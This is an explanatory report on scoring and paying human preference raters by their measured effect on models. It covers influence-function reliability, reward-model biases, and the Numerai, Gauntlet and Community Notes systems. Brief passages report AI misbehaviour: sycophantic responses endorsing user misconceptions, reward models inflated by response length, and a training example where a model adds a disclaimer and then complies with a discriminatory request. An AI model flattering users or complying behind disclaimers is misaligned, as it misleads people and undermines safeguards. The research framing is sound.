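They first added the writer's identifier to each example. The model's accuracy rose from 52.2% to 56.4% on OpenBookQA, a set of science questions, and from 82.9% to 84.5% on MultiNLI. It also rose on CommonsenseQA, a set of everyday questions, but that increase was not statistically significant.

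The model could often identify the writer from the text alone. On CommonsenseQA, it recognised the five most prolific writers with scores between 0.76 and 0.91, where 1 is perfect. Its scores were below 0.5 on MultiNLI.

Geva and colleagues then tested models on examples from writers with no examples in the training data. On OpenBookQA, accuracy was 12 to 23 percentage points lower than on a random test set of the same size, for all five groups of writers they tried. Results on CommonsenseQA and MultiNLI were mixed. To check whether the new writers' examples were simply harder, they moved 10% to 30% of a prolific writer's examples from the test set to the training set. Accuracy on that writer's remaining examples rose by 10 to 20 points on OpenBookQA and CommonsenseQA, so difficulty could not have been the main problem. Accuracy hardly changed on MultiNLI, perhaps because that dataset is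 much larger and depends less on a few writers.

Having the same writers in the training and test sets could distort a removal effect. Suppose one writer supplied 10% of the test set, and including their other examples in training raises accuracy on that tenth by 15 points. The writer gets credit for raising the overall test score by 1.5 points, even if the model answers everyone else's questions no better. The most prolific writers would gain the most. Geva and colleagues recommend using different people for the training and test sets, which would remove this advantage.

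Geva and colleagues studied contributors who wrote text, which reveals more about a person than a choice between two responses. Raters who only make choices can still have steady habits, such as preferring lists to paragraphs, and those who also write the prompts leave more for a model to recognise. How much these habits inflate the measured value of raters is an open question, because Geva and colleagues did not calculate the effect of removing any contributor or study preference comparisons.

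### The missing pay experiment

None of these experiments paid people according to their measured effect. There is no known controlled trial that did so with hired raters, though one may exist. Liu and colleagues give a reason companies might hesitate to pay this way, describing the finished model's performance as an "aggregate, delayed, and noisy proxy" for one annotator's effort.

Experiments on existing data cannot show how raters would behave if their pay depended on their measured effect, because the people who produced those data did not know that anyone would score them this way. Such raters might check facts more carefully. They might also try to guess what the test set rewards, or avoid difficult comparisons if they could choose their tasks. A company could test this by randomly assigning some raters to pay based on their effect and others to a fixed wage with the same average earnings,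 then having independent experts judge a sample of both groups' work. The sample would need to include comparisons that most raters get wrong. Otherwise, it would be hard to tell whether raters were giving more correct feedback or just agreeing with each other more often.

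## Experiments on how reliable the measurements are and which data score highly

Before basing pay on influence estimates, a company would want to know how well they predict the results of retraining. The usual check is the linear datamodeling score. Researchers draw many random subsets of the training data, often half of it each. For each subset, they add up the estimated influence of its examples to predict how a model trained on it will do on a particular test example. They then train a model on each subset and compare predicted and actual results by rank correlation, which is 1 if both put the subsets in the same order and about 0 if they are unrelated. The score is the average over many test examples.

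Estimates that are all ten times too large still put the subsets in the right order, so a good score does not show that the estimates are the right size. Ilyas and Engstrom had to rescale the predictions of TRAK and EK-FAC before plotting them against real results, because the predictions were not of the right order of magnitude. Pay based on such estimates would be wrong even if they ranked the raters correctly.

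### Early doubts

*Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile* (Basu, Pope and Feizi, 2020) found that influence functions estimated the effects of removing individual examples well for small networks but badly for large ones. For a tiny network trained on a small dataset of flower measurements, the correlation between estimated and actual effects was 0.97 with a training penalty on large parameters and 0.51 without it. Widening a network from 8 units to 50 lowered the correlation from 0.82 to 0.56. For a 50-layer network trained on ImageNet, a collection of 1.2 million photographs, the correlation was below 0.15.

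The retraining was partly responsible. When Basu and colleagues trained the ImageNet model slightly longer on all its data, the loss on one test image fell by 0.68, a change that could easily hide the effect of removing one training image. They suggested measuring the effect of groups of examples instead.

In *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022) offered a different explanation, that the formula estimates something other than the result of retraining. *Data Attribution in Adaptive Learning* calls this quantity a "proximal response". Roughly, it is the effect of making the finished model worse on one example while keeping its parameters and its other predictions close to where they were. For a rater, that is closer to the effect of making the model forget their comparisons than to that of never having hired them. The two effects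 can differ because a network trained from scratch without the rater's comparisons may reach a quite different solution.

Results for groups were better, at least on simple models. Koh and colleagues built 1,700 groups from each of several datasets, with each group containing 0.25% to 25% of the data. They made most of the groups out of similar examples to make the test as hard as possible. The rank correlation between estimated and actual effects was still 0.89 to 0.99. For the crowdworkers who wrote MultiNLI, the correlation was 0.77 to 0.86, depending on the genre of the test set.

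The crowdworker result comes closest to a direct check on estimates for individual raters, and it is encouraging. However, the model was a logistic regression that ignored word order and answered only 50.4% of the three-way questions correctly.

### Tests on language models

The most accurate predictions so far come from MAGIC. Ilyas and Engstrom fine-tuned Gemma-2B, a language model, on instructions and example answers, leaving out random sets of 1% of the data. MAGIC's predictions of the test loss had a correlation of 0.97 with the real losses. TRAK and EK-FAC did no better than guessing. For an image classifier, the correlation was 0.96 for MAGIC and 0.25 for the best earlier method.

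The comparison is somewhat unfair to the older methods, which are designed to predict the average of many training runs and so cannot predict how a single run will differ from it. *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution* tests them against such averages. EK-FAC estimates from ten copies of GPT-2 had a correlation of 0.46 with the average of five runs per subset. That is much better than guessing, but estimates with this correlation would still put many raters in the wrong order.

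Single examples are harder to assess than large subsets. *LoRIF* describes a check with 2,550 training runs that removed one of 1,024 passages at a time, or about 0.1% of the data. Even after averaging over 50 seeds, the better of two estimation methods had a correlation of only 0.40 with the measured effects. Noise left in the measurements may partly explain the low correlation.

The highest and lowest scores seem more trustworthy than those in the middle. In a second test, *LoRIF* scored 232,585 blocks of text for their influence on each of ten test passages, then retrained GPT-2 with either the highest-scoring or the lowest-scoring blocks removed. Removing the top 128 blocks, about 0.06% of the data, raised perplexity on the test passage by 0.87, and removing the bottom 128 lowered it by 0.07. Perplexity is roughly the number of words the model is choosing between at each step. Removing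 the top 1% raised it by 2.87 and removing the bottom 1% lowered it by 0.68, although removing data also shortened training, which probably accounts for some of the rise.

Estimates may also be more accurate for small datasets. *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution* (2025) reports that every method tested on one image collection improved as the number of training images shrank. This is encouraging for preference data, which is far scarcer than pretraining text. But none of these tests on language models removed one person's examples, which resemble one another more than randomly sampled examples do.

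### A rater who supplies 0.1% of the data

*Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation* provides numbers that can be used to estimate roughly how much chance differences between training runs would obscure the effect of one rater among a thousand. For random halves of the data, it compares how much results vary between runs on the same half (noise) with how much the average result varies from one half to another (signal). The ratio of the two variances was 0.39 for GPT-2 on Wikipedia text, 0.19 for BERT, another small language model, on a question-answering task, and 3.43 for an image classifier.

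When the measured subset is a smaller share of the data, the signal shrinks but the noise stays about the same. Suppose that each of n examples adds a fixed amount to the result, and that these amounts have variance v. The total for a random half then has a variance of nv/4, and the total for a random 0.1% has a variance of about nv/1000, so the ratio of noise to signal is about 250 times larger for the 0.1% subset.

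If a company retrains R times without each rater and averages the results, the correlation between the measured effects and the true ones is

correlation = 1 / √(1 + ratio/R)

| Task | Ratio for a random half | Ratio for a random 0.1% | Correlation with one run per rater | Runs per rater for a correlation of 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, question answering | 0.19 | 48 | 0.14 | 200 |
| GPT-2, Wikipedia text | 0.39 | 98 | 0.10 | 420 |
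| Image classifier | 3.43 | 860 | 0.03 | 3,700 |

A company that retrained GPT-2 once without each of its 1,000 raters would thus get a ranking determined mostly by chance. A reliable ranking would take about 420,000 runs. Wang and Jia similarly found a near-zero correlation when they measured the effects of removing individual images with different seeds.

The calculation is probably too pessimistic for real raters, because it treats each one as a random sample of the data. One rater's comparisons tend to have similar effects, helpful if the rater is careful and harmful if not, so the effects accumulate. If the effects of individual comparisons have a standard deviation of one unit, the totals for raters who each supply a random 1,000 comparisons will have a standard deviation of about √1000, or 32 units. If raters' average effects also vary with a standard deviation of just a tenth of a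 unit, this adds a spread of 100 units to their totals, for a combined standard deviation of about 105. The number of runs needed for GPT-2 then falls by a factor of 11, to 38 per rater.

The ratios describe single test examples, and averaging over a whole test set could change the result. It would cancel some of the noise but also some of the signal, since a rater may help on some questions and harm on others. Pairing runs by seed could also change the result, because it should reduce noise more when two training sets differ by 0.1% than when they differ by half, as the two models are less likely to diverge.

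Influence estimates avoid most of this computation, since 50 trained models are enough to estimate every rater's effect 50 times. But confirming that the averaged estimates are right for such small contributors requires the retraining they were meant to replace.

*f-INE* proposes replacing the usual score with a statistical test of how easily one could distinguish models trained with certain data from models trained without it. The test measures the size of an effect but not its direction, so a company could use it only to identify which raters have effects distinguishable from random noise.

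### Rare examples

Some training examples strongly affect very few test cases. Feldman and Zhang (2020), in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, trained thousands of image classifiers on random subsets of the data. They estimated each training image's effect on every test image by comparing models that had seen the training image with models that had not. They found many pairs in which one unusual training image made a large difference to one similar-looking test image. In most cases, no other training image affected that test image as much. The network had in effect memorised the training image, which helped it classify a rare case that it could not have worked out from common ones.

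A correct comparison about a rare drug may work the same way. If the comparison raises the chance of a right answer by 30 percentage points on one of 2,000 test questions, its average effect is 0.015 points. A comparison that adds 0.03 points on each of 1,000 of the questions has the same average effect.

The payment for the rare comparison would also depend heavily on which questions are in the test set. If one user question in 2,000 is about this drug, a random test set of 2,000 questions has a 37% chance of containing none, and the rater would then earn nothing for the comparison. There is a 26% chance that the test set contains two or more, and the rater would then earn at least twice the expected amount. Someone who rates emails faces much less of this risk, because any large test set will contain plenty of emails.

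At the other extreme, a single example can affect many test cases that look nothing like it. *LoRIF* describes one that two estimation methods ranked as the most influential for a wide range of sensitive questions. In it, a user asks for a discriminatory speech under the pretext of writing fiction, and the response notes the safety problem, adds a disclaimer and then complies. The questions covered topics such as the psychology of verbal abuse and a consumer-protection case, and a search for similar text did not find the example. The researchers suggest that the model had learned a general pattern of adding a disclaimer and then complying. If so, approving that one response could have done more harm than many careless choices about emails.

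### Learnable examples

Mindermann and colleagues (2022), in *Prioritized Training on Points that are Learnable, Worth Learning, and Not Yet Learnt*, looked for the examples that would help a model most at each stage of its training. A simple rule is to train on whatever the model currently gets most wrong, but this picks out mislabelled examples. Their method uses a second model, trained on separate held-out data, to estimate how predictable each example is:

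priority = loss of the model in training − loss of the held-out model

With the losses from earlier, 0.13 for an expected choice and 2.13 for a surprising one, the rule would treat preference comparisons as follows:

| Comparison | Model in training | Held-out model | Priority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Already learned | 0.13 | 0.13 | 0 |
| Careless mistake | 2.13 | 2.13 | 0 |
| Learnable but not yet learned | 2.13 | 0.13 | 2.00 |
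| Pharmacist's choice, if ordinary raters labelled the held-out data | 2.13 | 2.13 | 0 |
| Pharmacist's choice, if pharmacists labelled the held-out data | 2.13 | 0.13 | 2.00 |

On Clothing-1M, a large collection of clothing photographs from the web, the method needed 18 times fewer training steps than random selection and reached 2% higher accuracy. This is good evidence for training on learnable examples first. But as the last two rows show, the method cannot tell an expert's unpopular choice from a mistake unless the held-out data reflect the same expertise. The results in the analysis of pay by effect also depended on who supplied the test answers.

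### When high values pick poor training sets

Data with high Shapley values do not always make a good training set. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2024) prove in *Rethinking Data Shapley for Data Selection Tasks* that choosing the highest-valued examples can be no better than choosing at random unless the utility function has a suitable form. Ten raters can form 1,023 non-empty coalitions, and Shapley values summarize the utilities of all of them in only ten numbers. Two utility functions can therefore produce the same ten values even when the best team of five raters is different under each.

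They also identify a case where the method works perfectly. If each rater has a fixed quality, and a coalition's score always rises with the sum of its members' qualities, the raters with the highest Shapley values form the best team of any given size. These conditions may roughly hold in a pool where some people are careful and others careless. They don't hold in the earlier pool with many interchangeable raters on each of ten topics, because the value of adding someone there depends on who is already in the team.

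Data only loosely connected to what the model learned can also get high influence scores. Sindlinger and colleagues tested this by training small GPT-2 models with and without sentences containing a certain grammatical pattern or fact. They kept the test questions that only the model trained with those sentences got right, and checked how many of the ten highest-scoring training sentences for each question contained the pattern or fact.

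The share was as high as 86% for sentences like "There are few cars" but at most 30% for sentences like "The boy hurt himself", although an ordinary keyword search found the right sentences of the second kind every time. For facts, it was at most 35%. In models trained on Wikipedia, two thirds of the highest-scoring sentences for a fact such as Paris being the capital of France mentioned only one of the two places. Scaling all gradients to the same length also caused errors, because it gave undue weight to fragments such as "Buenos Aires, October 23."

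Some of these scores may be right, since a model can learn about Paris from sentences that don't mention France. Removing the sentences about supported facts also lowered accuracy on those facts by only three to four percentage points, so the model had other sources of evidence. But a payment scheme based on these scores could pay people who mention Paris often more than the person who stated the fact. Sindlinger and colleagues warn of "unfair compensation". They studied pretraining text rather than preference comparisons, and used only one random seed.

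### Choices that a reward model overrules

A rater's data can have the intended effect only if the reward model learns what the rater meant. In *SEAL*, Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues (2025) examined how far this happens, using 160,800 of Anthropic's comparisons about helpfulness and harmlessness. They compared a public reward model before and after it trained on these comparisons.

Training increased the share of comparisons on which the model gave the rater's chosen response the higher score, from 57% to 74%. On the other 26%, the trained model still scored the rejected response higher, even though it had trained on those choices. The abstract attributes this figure to "portions of the dataset", but the paper calculates it over all the comparisons.

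Revel and colleagues also had GPT-4 Turbo label each response for 19 features, including helpfulness and harmlessness. From these labels they worked out which response it considered better. It saw no difference in 73% of comparisons. The last column below covers the rest:

| Reward model before and after training | Share of comparisons | GPT-4 Turbo agreed with the rater |
|---|---|---|
| Agreed with the rater both times | 48% | 86% |
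| Disagreed, then agreed | 26% | 74% |
| Disagreed both times | 18% | 34% |
| Agreed, then disagreed | 8% | 47% |

The raters may have chosen badly in the overruled comparisons, or the reward model may have failed to learn from good choices. The table offers some support for both explanations. If GPT-4 Turbo had a preference equally often in the last two rows, it agreed with the rater in about 38% of the overruled comparisons and with the reward model in the other 62%.

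That isn't independent proof that the raters were wrong, because both judges are language models that learned from large amounts of text, and Revel and colleagues suspect that they share an idea of helpfulness that differs from the raters'. The researchers often could not tell the two responses apart themselves, so many of the overruled choices were probably close calls in which neither the rater nor the model was necessarily at fault.

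A second experiment points more clearly to the reward model. Revel and colleagues had another language model rewrite 1% of the comparisons in a different tone while keeping the meaning. In the cases where helpfulness and harmlessness had not changed, the reward model's agreement with the raters fell by three percentage points. The odds that it would switch to favoring the rejected response were 13% higher when the preferred response became less positive in tone, and 12% higher when the rejected one became more positive. The raters did not cause these switches, unless tone was one of their reasons for choosing.

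Training on the comparisons taught the model much of what Anthropic wanted. Other things being equal, a harmless response scored 0.85 points lower than a harmful one before training and 2.09 points higher afterwards. The bonus for eloquent writing fell from 1.40 points to 0.81, so the human feedback reduced but didn't remove a bias towards fluent prose that the model had acquired elsewhere.

### Length and accuracy

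Reward models often give too much weight to length. Singhal, Goyal and colleagues (2023), in *A Long Way to Go*, found that reinforcement learning raised reward scores largely by making responses longer. Rewarding length alone produced most of the improvement gained from training with a reward model. They concluded that the problem came mainly from the reward models, which were easily swayed by small biases towards length in the preference data.

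*Scalable Oversight by Accounting for Unreliable Feedback* attributes more of the problem to the raters. It argues that reward models undervalue factual accuracy because people often lack the knowledge or time to check facts, so their choices do not reflect what they really want.

A small calculation shows how this could happen without any rater preferring false answers. Suppose that only 30% of raters notice a factual error. They pick the accurate response 95% of the time, and the others choose at random. The accurate response then wins 0.3 × 0.95 + 0.7 × 0.5 = 63.5% of comparisons. Suppose also that when two responses differ only in length, which everyone can see, 70% of raters pick the longer one. In the Bradley-Terry model, the lead in score that corresponds to a winning share of s is log(s/(1 − s)):

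| Feature | Share of comparisons won | Lead in score |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, among raters who notice the error | 95% | 2.94 |
| Length, among all raters | 70% | 0.85 |
| Accuracy, among all raters | 63.5% | 0.55 |

The raters who can see both features care far more about accuracy, but the reward model would learn to prefer a long, wrong answer to a short, right one. The workshop paper proposes adjusting the Bradley-Terry formula to account for how well each rater's feedback is likely to match their real preferences. In this example, a company that knew only 30% of raters notice errors could recover the lead of 2.94. The paper reports that its adjustment made models give more weight to factual accuracy. The adjustment is hard to apply because it requires knowing how reliable each person is on each kind of question, which is much of what a company hopes to learn by measuring raters.

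### Agreeable answers

Raters can also wrongly favour responses that agree with the user. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2023) analysed Anthropic's helpfulness comparisons and found that whether a response matched the user's views was among the best predictors of which response the rater preferred. In separate tests, both people and reward models sometimes preferred a well-written response that endorsed a user's misconception to one that corrected it.

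In these cases the reward model did learn the raters' preferences. Training a better model on the same choices would not help, and might reproduce the preference for flattery more faithfully. Reviewers in the later audit by Min and colleagues also faulted the raters, rejecting many of the original choices.

A company could find out which explanation applies by having experts recheck a sample of the choices that conflict with its reward model's scores, without showing them what the raters chose. If the experts reject most of these choices, the raters need clearer instructions, more time or more knowledge. If the experts agree with them, the problem is in the model or its inputs, as with the reward model that scored summaries without the original texts. Low scores alone do not distinguish these cases, so a company that dismissed its lowest-scoring raters could lose people whose feedback was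 right.

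## Systems that already score contributors by their effect or by the final result

Outside preference rating, a few organisations already score thousands of contributors by how much each improves a combined result or by whether each matched the final one. None of these systems is a controlled trial, so their histories can show that a scoring rule is workable, what faults its operators found and how people responded to it, but not whether it made contributions more correct.

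### Numerai's first attempts to pay for effect

Numerai, a hedge fund founded in 2015, had more than $900 million in assets in December 2026, according to Hedgeweek's *Numerai AUM surges towards $1bn as AI hedge fund prepares soft-close*. Outside participants build models that predict how stocks will do and submit the predictions. They can stake the company's cryptocurrency, NMR, on them. According to Numerai's *Staking*, the company pays more NMR for a good score and destroys part of the stake for a bad one. Numerai trades on the stake-weighted average of the predictions, which it calls the Meta Model. Participants are much like raters whose data a company pools, with later stock returns serving as the test set. Because participants put up money in advance, Numerai can charge them for negative contributions, which few employers could do to a rater.

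Numerai used to pay contributors mainly for how well their predictions correlated with a target, a processed measure of later returns. An optimizer turns the Meta Model into a portfolio and limits how far that portfolio can depend on any one known feature of stocks. Someone whose predictions relied heavily on one such feature could therefore earn large payouts while contributing little to the portfolio. Numerai's *True Contribution Details* describes a score, launched in 2022, that was meant to base pay on the effect on portfolio returns instead.

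The first version was a removal effect. Numerai left out one participant at a time, rebuilt the portfolio and compared the returns. It found four faults:

- Two people with identical predictions but different stakes would get different scores.
- Someone with no stake always scored zero, so newcomers could not learn how good their predictions were.
- Someone with a small stake always scored close to zero.
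- The optimizer started from the fund's current holdings and limited how much it could trade, so scores depended on past portfolios that participants knew nothing about.

The faults involving stakes arise because a removal effect grows with the size of the contribution. Numerai solved this by calculating how much the portfolio's return would change if a participant's stake grew very slightly. The same step leads from removal effects to influence functions. A single optimization gives everyone's score, and identical predictions get identical scores whatever the stake. Since pay is the score multiplied by the stake, splitting a stake between two accounts gains nothing. To deal with the remaining fault, Numerai ran the calculation on a hypothetical portfolio with no limit on trading.

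Numerai also set a random half of the stakes to zero before each calculation, did this 100 times and averaged the results. The score is therefore similar to the Banzhaf value, which also averages a contributor's effect over random halves of the pool. When Numerai repeated the whole procedure with different random halves, the two sets of scores had a correlation of 99.5%. This shows that 100 repetitions average out the randomness Numerai added, but not how much a participant's score would change with another month's stock returns.

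### Why Numerai replaced True Contribution

Participants could stake on correlation, True Contribution or both, and many with large stakes chose correlation alone. Numerai later complained that many large stakers had persistently negative True Contribution, far below that of its own benchmark models, yet could still earn money. The average return on stakes was 30.65% over a year in which the Meta Model and the fund had performed poorly. The problem was the choice Numerai offered more than the True Contribution score, because contributors with harmful effects had good reason to choose to be paid for accuracy instead.

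Making True Contribution compulsory would have closed this gap, but Numerai had come to see the score as a black box. Participants could not calculate it themselves, and it depended on the size of the funds and on the optimizer's settings, which differed between the company's two funds and changed from time to time.

One participant argued in the forum thread *TC isn't really True Contribution* that the score favoured models that were noisy or unlike the others. The post said people had stopped trying to predict returns well and were submitting random variations, including models negatively correlated with the target, to see what scored highly. Another participant replied that noise can make scores large but not consistently positive, so random predictions should average zero over enough rounds. That seems right about the long run, but it doesn't answer the complaint about trial and error.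 People who can't calculate their score have little choice but to experiment, and they may mistake a lucky run for a good model.

For rounds starting on or after January 2, 2024, Numerai replaced True Contribution with Meta Model Contribution (MMC), a simplified version of a score it had used before. Numerai said that MMC was more stable, that participants could calculate it on their own computers, and that the company's performance had been most stable when it paid for MMC. The last reason is weak evidence because the market also changed between the periods being compared. Numerai had also been preparing a new target with most of the optimizer's adjustments built in, so that a contribution measured against the target would be close to a contribution to the portfolio.

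### How the contribution score works

MMC began with a question from Numerai's founder, Richard Craib. If a participant's stake rose by a small amount, how much would the Meta Model's correlation with the target change? Write p for the participant's predictions and m for the Meta Model's, both rescaled to have a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 1. Write y for the target with its mean subtracted, and n for the number of stocks. The calculation in Numerai's *Meta Model Contribution (MMC)* is then

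MMC = (1/n) yᵀ(p − ρm)

where ρ is the correlation between the participant's predictions and the Meta Model's. Subtracting ρm removes the part of the predictions that the Meta Model already contains. Multiplying out gives a form that is easier to interpret:

MMC = cov(p, y) − ρ × cov(m, y)

This answers Craib's question. Adding a small amount ε of p to the Meta Model raises its covariance with the target by ε × cov(p, y). It also raises the standard deviation of the combined predictions from 1 to about 1 + ερ. Correlation is covariance divided by the standard deviations, so the new covariance is divided by 1 + ερ, which subtracts about ε × ρ × cov(m, y). The net change in correlation is proportional to MMC.

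The score therefore rewards people for being right where the group is not. The subtraction leaves only the participant's departures from the group, which earn credit when they point the same way as the returns. A perfect copy of the Meta Model scores zero, however accurate it is, and someone who departs from the group and is wrong scores below zero. In the medicine example, the pharmacist would do well under this rule if something outside the pool of raters established the right dose.

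### The payout rule in 2026

Numerai has kept paying for plain correlation (CORR) alongside MMC, and has changed the mix several times:

| From | Score that determines the payout |
|---|---|
| January 2, 2024 | 0.5 × CORR + 2 × MMC |
| January 1, 2026 | 0.75 × CORR + 2.25 × MMC |
| August 28, 2026 | 3 × CORR + 15 × MMC, measured over 60 days |
| November 6, 2026 | 8 × NCORR + 32 × NMMC, measured over 60 days |

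Numerai (2026) announced the January change in its newsletter. The November scores, defined in Numerai's *Scoring*, measure the same two things after neutralization, an adjustment that removes the part of a prediction that certain known factors explain. Under this rule, a participant can gain up to 200% of their stake in a round or lose all of it. Numerai also planned to start reducing the winnings of people whose predictions change a lot from one submission to the next on November 14.

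The idea behind True Contribution survived in Numerai Signals, a separate tournament. Numerai's *Meta Portfolio Contribution (MPC)* defines a Signals score as the change in a combined portfolio's score when a participant's stake rises slightly. numerapi, a widely used software library, lists this score as "meta_portfolio_contribution" among those that determine payouts in its *Round score and payout configuration*. Because the score belongs to Signals, the listing does not contradict the account above. Numerai also planned to replace this score with 0.5 × NCORR + 2 × NMMC for Signals rounds from September 25, 2026.

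Under the August rule, accuracy and contribution carry nearly equal weight for someone whose predictions are unrelated to the Meta Model's. The multipliers for contribution are three to five times those for accuracy, but the two scores are on different scales. According to Numerai's *Definitions*, targets take five values from 0 to 1, with half of all stocks at the middle value and a tenth at the two extremes combined, which gives a standard deviation of 0.22. MMC is a covariance with this target, so this person's MMC is only about 0.22 times their correlation. If their correlation is c, they earn 3c for accuracy and 15 × 0.22c, or about 3.4c, for contribution.

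The next table applies the August rule to four invented participants in a round where the Meta Model's correlation with the target is 0.03. It leaves out a transformation that gives extreme predictions more weight in CORR.

| Participant | Correlation with target | Correlation with Meta Model | MMC | Change in stake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact copy of the Meta Model | 0.03 | 1 | 0 | +9.0% |
| Weaker near-copy | 0.02 | 0.9 | −0.0016 | +3.7% |
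| Independent and right | 0.02 | 0.2 | +0.0031 | +10.7% |
| Independent and wrong | −0.01 | 0.2 | −0.0036 | −8.4% |

The near-copy still makes money, even though giving it more weight would make the Meta Model worse. The mixed rule has reduced the problem Numerai complained about but not removed it.

Some participants objected that the rule overcorrected. In the thread *MMC staking starts Jan 2, 2024*, one said it was unfair that MMC ignores what a model has already contributed to the Meta Model. A poster who appears to work for Numerai replied that someone with a positive correlation and no MMC has only a model that others already supply. The participant answered that if the Meta Model predicted the target perfectly, everyone's MMC would be zero, even for the people whose models went into it. The participant later added that Numerai has to rebuild the Meta Model every round, and that people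 would stop submitting models if they earned nothing. Both are right, as in the example of the ten interchangeable email raters, where the company needs at least one rater but no particular one. Paying contributors something for accuracy alone is a crude way to keep them.

### Stock returns as an outside test

The formula also shows why Numerai's approach is difficult to transfer to preference comparisons. If a company had no outside answers and used the pool's own average as the target, y would equal m, cov(p, y) would equal ρ and cov(m, y) would equal 1. Everyone's score would then be ρ − ρ, which is zero. Nobody could earn anything for correcting the pool's average, because it would be correct by definition.

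Numerai avoids this by scoring predictions against stock returns, which arrive weeks later and which no participant controls. A rater's choice between two condolence letters has no such outcome to be checked against. Some rating tasks do, such as whether advice worked, but a company would have to collect that data. Otherwise it has to pay for trusted answers.

A company that scores contributors with an outside test still has to choose what to pay them for, which is another form of the problem of choosing a utility function. In 2026, Numerai paid on three targets: one based on 20 days of returns, one based on 60 days, and one called Jupiter, which adjusted differently for known factors. A contributor whose predictions were equally good all year could have seen their pay rise or fall with each change of target.

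Numerai's fund grew its assets by more than 67% in the year to December 2026, so a business can grow while paying contributors this way. Numerai also changed its data and targets during that year, so we can't tell how much the payment rule helped.

### Paying for measured reductions in loss

Gauntlet is a payment system for training a language model across computers that belong to strangers, who earn cryptocurrency for taking part. Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2025) describe it in *Incentivizing Permissionless Distributed Learning of LLMs*. Each participant trains on some text and sends in a proposed update to the model. The system first screens out participants who are offline, unreliable or out of step with the rest. It then measures the model's loss before and after applying one person's update:

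credit = loss before the update − loss after it

If an update reduces the loss from 2.500 to 2.498, the credit is 0.002. Differences this small are noisy, so the system treats each round as a contest and keeps a running skill rating for every participant, similar to a chess rating.

Gauntlet tests each update alone against the same starting model, so two copies of a good update would both get full credit. Scoring each update by the effect of removing it could give both of them none. Full credit for copies would make copying the easiest way to earn money, so Gauntlet assigns participants different text and compares how much each update helps on its sender's text and on other text. An update computed from the assigned text should help more on that text, while a copy of another participant's update should not.

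Lidin and colleagues used the system to train a model with 1.2 billion parameters and paid participants for their measured contributions. They report that the model was competitive with conventional training, step for step. This is evidence that a company can measure many people's effects on a language model during training and pay for them, without retraining the model for each person. It doesn't show that the same would work for human judgement, because the participants supplied computing power and the test was how well the model predicted ordinary text, which none of them had written for the purpose. A reward model's loss on held-out comparisons can be just as easy to compute, but raters supply the answers to those comparisons.

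### Community Notes and agreement across viewpoints

Community Notes, the fact-checking programme on the social network X, scores its raters by the final result instead of by their effect on it. Volunteers write notes that add context to misleading posts, and other volunteers rate the notes as helpful or not. X shows a note publicly if enough contributors "from different points of view" rate it helpful.

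An earlier version chose notes by counting votes. Mohammadi, Chinichian and colleagues (2026), in *From Birdwatch to Community Notes, from Twitter to X*, describe how contributors tended to rate notes by political allies as helpful, which led the company to adopt a method that looks for agreement between opposing sides. Chuai, Lenzini and Pröllochs (2026), in *Consensus Stability of Community Notes on X*, give the formula that predicts how rater u will rate note n:

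predicted rating = μ + i_u + i_n + f_u × f_n

Here μ is the general tendency to rate notes as helpful, and i_u is this rater's leniency. The product f_u × f_n accounts for viewpoint, and is positive when the rater's position matches the note's slant and negative when they clash. The remaining term, i_n, is the note's helpfulness beyond what viewpoint explains, and X uses it to decide whether to display the note.

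Suppose 70 raters have a position of +1 and 30 have a position of −1, a helpful rating counts as 1 and an unhelpful one as 0, and μ and all the leniencies are zero. One note pleases everyone on the larger side and nobody on the smaller one. Another pleases 60% of each side:

| Note | Larger side | Smaller side | Share of all votes | Slant (f_n) | Helpfulness (i_n) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partisan | 100% | 0% | 70% | 0.5 | 0.5 |
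| Cross-party | 60% | 60% | 60% | 0 | 0.6 |

The partisan note wins a majority vote, but the cross-party note has the higher helpfulness score. The two sides in effect count equally, no matter how many raters each has. The real algorithm estimates the raters' positions from their past ratings. It also penalises large values of i_n five times as heavily as large values of f_n, so it explains support by viewpoint where possible.

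X then scores the raters. An earlier edition of the programme's guide, Community Notes' *Contributor helpfulness scores*, gives the formula as

rater score = (s − 10h) / t

where t is the number of valid ratings a person has made and s is how many of them matched the note's eventual status, "Helpful" or "Not Helpful". The penalty h counts notes the person rated as helpful that other raters overwhelmingly marked as harassment or abuse. A rating is valid only if the person made it within 48 hours of the note's creation and before the status was known. Someone with 40 matches in 50 valid ratings scores 0.80, but endorsing a single abusive note reduces that to 0.60. Under that edition, the algorithm ran a second time using only people who scored at least 0.66 and met a few other conditions. Mohammadi and colleagues describe a similar measure in the current system, called rating impact, which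 new contributors have to build up before they can write notes.

Siding with the majority is not enough to get a good rater score. When a rater on the larger side endorses the partisan note, the rating helps their score only if the note becomes "Helpful", and counts against them if it becomes "Not Helpful".

The rater score doesn't measure effect either, because X does not estimate what would have happened to a note without a given rater. People can get a nearly perfect score without changing any outcome if they rate only notes with an obvious verdict, and they get no extra credit for ratings that settle close cases. Notes that never reach a verdict don't count towards the score, so X learns little about people's judgement on the most disputed notes. Known-answer questions have the same weakness when they are chosen because their answers are certain.

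Agreement between political opponents is better evidence than agreement among allies, because opponents are less likely to share a bias. But they can still share a mistake, as most raters did in the medicine example. Accurate notes can also fail to win support from both sides. Mohammadi and colleagues cite a report by the Center for Countering Digital Hate that found X never showed 74% of accurate notes about the 2024 US presidential election. People who rated those notes as helpful were correct but got no credit.

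The verdicts on notes that raters are scored against can change after they have rated. Chuai and colleagues analysed 437,396 notes with 35 million ratings. X displayed 43,782 of the notes, and 30.2% of those later lost their helpful status and disappeared. Notes received many more ratings once they became visible. Raters with views similar to the writer's became more supportive and those with opposing views more negative, and the researchers' analysis suggests that this backlash was a substantial cause of the disappearances. Notes on health and politics, and notes on posts by influential users, were more likely to disappear. The 30.2% figure is therefore not the share of displayed notes that were wrong.

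Some of the later ratings are organised. Columbia Journalism Review reported that the owner of a Telegram channel with more than 160,000 subscribers asked them to vote down a note on one of his or her posts on X. About a day later the note had lost its status. Researchers at the Tow Center found at least twenty more such requests from this channel and a second one, although the timing alone does not prove that these campaigns succeeded.

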